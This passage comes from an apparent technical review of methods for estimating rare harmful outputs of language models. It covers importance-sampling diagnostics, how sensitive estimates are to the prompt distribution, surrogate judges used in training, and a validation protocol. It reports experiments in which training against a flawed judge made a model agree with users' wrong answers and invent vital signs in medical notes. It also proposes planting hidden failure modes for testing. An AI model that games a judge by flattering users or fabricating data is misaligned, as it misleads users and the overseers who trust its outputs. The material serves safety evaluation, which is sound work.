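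When the shape parameter of the fitted curve is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance and the estimate converges quickly. Between 0.5 and 0.7, the variance is infinite, but the estimates are still useful because the method replaces the largest weights with smoother values from the curve. Above 0.7, Vehtari and colleagues recommend a warning that the estimate is likely to be unstable. At 1 or more, the bias can be large at any practical sample size.

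The parameter k is the reciprocal of the tail index introduced earlier. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) explains that k therefore determines the order at which the Rényi divergence between target and proposal becomes infinite.

A high k̂ is good evidence that the proposal fits badly. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) points out that smoothing the weights can't repair a proposal that is too far from the target. But a low k̂ is much weaker evidence of a good fit, because Vehtari and colleagues' check uses only the observed weights.

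In the earlier two-route example, nearly every batch misses the target's main route, and all the weights in it are equal. The effective sample size is then at its maximum and there is no heavy tail for k̂ to detect, yet the estimate is ten times too low.

Another possible check is the average weight, which should be 1 over all the proposal's outputs. If the proposal misses a tenth of the target's ordinary behaviour, the average will usually come out near 0.9. But if the missing route has a probability of one in a billion, the average falls by only one billionth, which is too little to detect. Applying these checks to the harmful outputs alone doesn't reveal the missing route either.

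Yang and colleagues treat effective sample size as a measure of how stable the observed weights are. They use reference probabilities calculated by a different method to check whether their proposals cover the events.

### When the distribution changes

A surrogate that passes all these tests on one distribution of prompts may still be wrong on another. The true probability itself can differ greatly between distributions. For example, Eshra and colleagues used a staged method called RARETRAP to estimate the probability of very long or repetitive answers. RARETRAP builds random prompts from the word representations of a small language model, and replacing that model with another changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

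Estimates of how often a model misbehaves can depend heavily on how the test prompts were built, and no source of prompts gave consistently higher estimates. Qwen3.8-27B gave highly repetitive answers to 5% of prompts built with one small Qwen model and 0.09% of those built with another. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B gave excessively long answers to 55% of prompts built from its own word representations and 0.9% of those built with a small Qwen model.

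Eshra and colleagues describe their results as "controlled reference measures" for comparing models. In each of the four settings they checked against plain sampling, the average of five runs agreed with it, but they make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events. The prompts were also unlike normal requests, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them in the test of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

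Developers should therefore report the prompt distribution alongside validation results, and should test on more than one. Even if a surrogate learned the target's exact rate on the first set of Qwen prompts, using that rate for the second set would give an estimate wrong by a factor of more than 50.

Optimisation can also change the distribution, which matters when developers use a surrogate as a training signal. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with a cheap judge that replaces expensive human ratings. In its idealised description, training multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(β × the judge's score), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A larger β shifts more probability towards high-scoring outputs.

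Suppose the judge scores every output correctly except one bad output, which has a probability of one in a million and scores 1 point higher than all the others. Averaged over the outputs the model produces before training, the judge's error is only a millionth of a point. But at β = 13.8, training multiplies the odds of the bad output by about a million, so the model produces it half the time.

Dandapanthula and colleagues demonstrated a milder version with Qwen3.8-27B. The model answered trivia questions after a user had expressed belief in a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. Before training, the model was wrong 3.1% of the time. At β = 4, the error rate rose to 37.7%. (They calculated the effect of training exactly, which was possible because they allowed only two answers to each question.)

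Correcting the judge with ordinary samples barely helped. After 256 correct labels on answers from the original model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and gave no information about the judge's mistake.

Their solution, envelope sampling, considers every scoring function within a set distance of the judge. For each output, it finds the highest probability that training on any of these functions could give, then samples outputs to label in proportion to those probabilities. With this method, half the labelled answers were wrong, and 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer took about 450 draws, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

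They also tested the method on notes of medical appointments. The judge rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, and a language model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those eight notes came from the original model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When they were envelope samples, the share fell to 1.0%. Another language model labelled the notes in place of physicians, so this is weaker evidence about real clinical quality.

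The method assumes that the true ratings are fairly close to the judge's, which developers usually can't verify. But its main lesson, that some of the test data should come from the distribution that training will produce, applies to any surrogate used in training.

### A worked protocol

Suppose a team wants to know whether a harm-weighted surrogate estimates one-in-a-million harms better than an ordinary one. The team can run the target ten million times for testing, and it sets aside another ten million runs. Before training begins, it writes down the prompt distribution, the definition of harm, the value of α, the thresholds it will test and the total compute for each method.

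The first test uses several hundred events whose probabilities the team can calculate without the surrogate. Some can be tokens, for which the team adds up the target's next-token probabilities, as Yang and colleagues did. Others can be planted behaviours, whose probability is how often the trigger appears multiplied by how often the target then misbehaves. The probabilities should range from one in a thousand to one in a billion, so the team can see whether the errors grow as events become rarer. The team should repeat each estimate and report the error that 95% of the repeats stay within, because an average over a few repeats can miss a rare but very large error.

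A separate group should plant one or more failure modes and keep the details secret from the surrogate's developers. These modes should be absent from everything the developers see, including the training data, the proposal's search signal and the examples used for tuning. If the developers' method detects all ten of ten hidden modes, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of missing another is still 26%, and this limit applies only to modes similar to those ten.

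The team then uses the ten million test runs to check a continuous danger score at several thresholds. At a threshold that one run in 100 exceeds, the team can expect 100,000 exceedances and a relative error of 0.3% in the observed rate. At one in 10,000 the error is about 3%, and at one in a million, with ten exceedances expected, it is 32%. For yes-or-no harms, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000 would raise about a thousand false alarms, few enough for people to check by hand. They should also check a sample of unflagged outputs for harms that the judge missed.

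The team should report results for the body and the tail separately, because an average of the two would mostly reflect the body. The body result is the ordinary log loss on all test outputs. The tail results are the error in ln q for each known event and each route, along with the loss at the chosen α.

The team should compare the tail-weighted surrogate with a baseline of the same size, trained on average loss with the same total compute. That total includes the compute used to find harmful examples, train any proposal and try different weights. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, training a single proposal took 38,400 outputs, so if the tail-weighted surrogate relies on such a proposal, the baseline should get at least that much extra data. The team should train both kinds of surrogate several times with different random starting values.

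Parulekar and Liu followed part of this procedure. They tuned their method on tokens common enough to measure by plain sampling, developed it on four input distributions, and fixed its design before testing it on four others.

The final estimate needs fresh data because choosing the best of many surrogates favours those that scored well by chance. If 20 surrogates are equally good and their test scores differ only through random noise, the best score will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations better than the average. The team should freeze the chosen surrogate and any proposal, then draw new samples for the estimate.

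The ten million runs set aside provide a last check. If the surrogate predicts a probability of one in a million, these runs should contain about ten harmful events, and a count below 4 or above 17 would be good evidence against the estimate. If it predicts one in a billion, the runs will probably contain no harmful events, but there would still be a 90% chance of seeing none if the true probability were ten times higher. The team would then have to rely on how accurate the surrogate had been for equally rare events with known probabilities.
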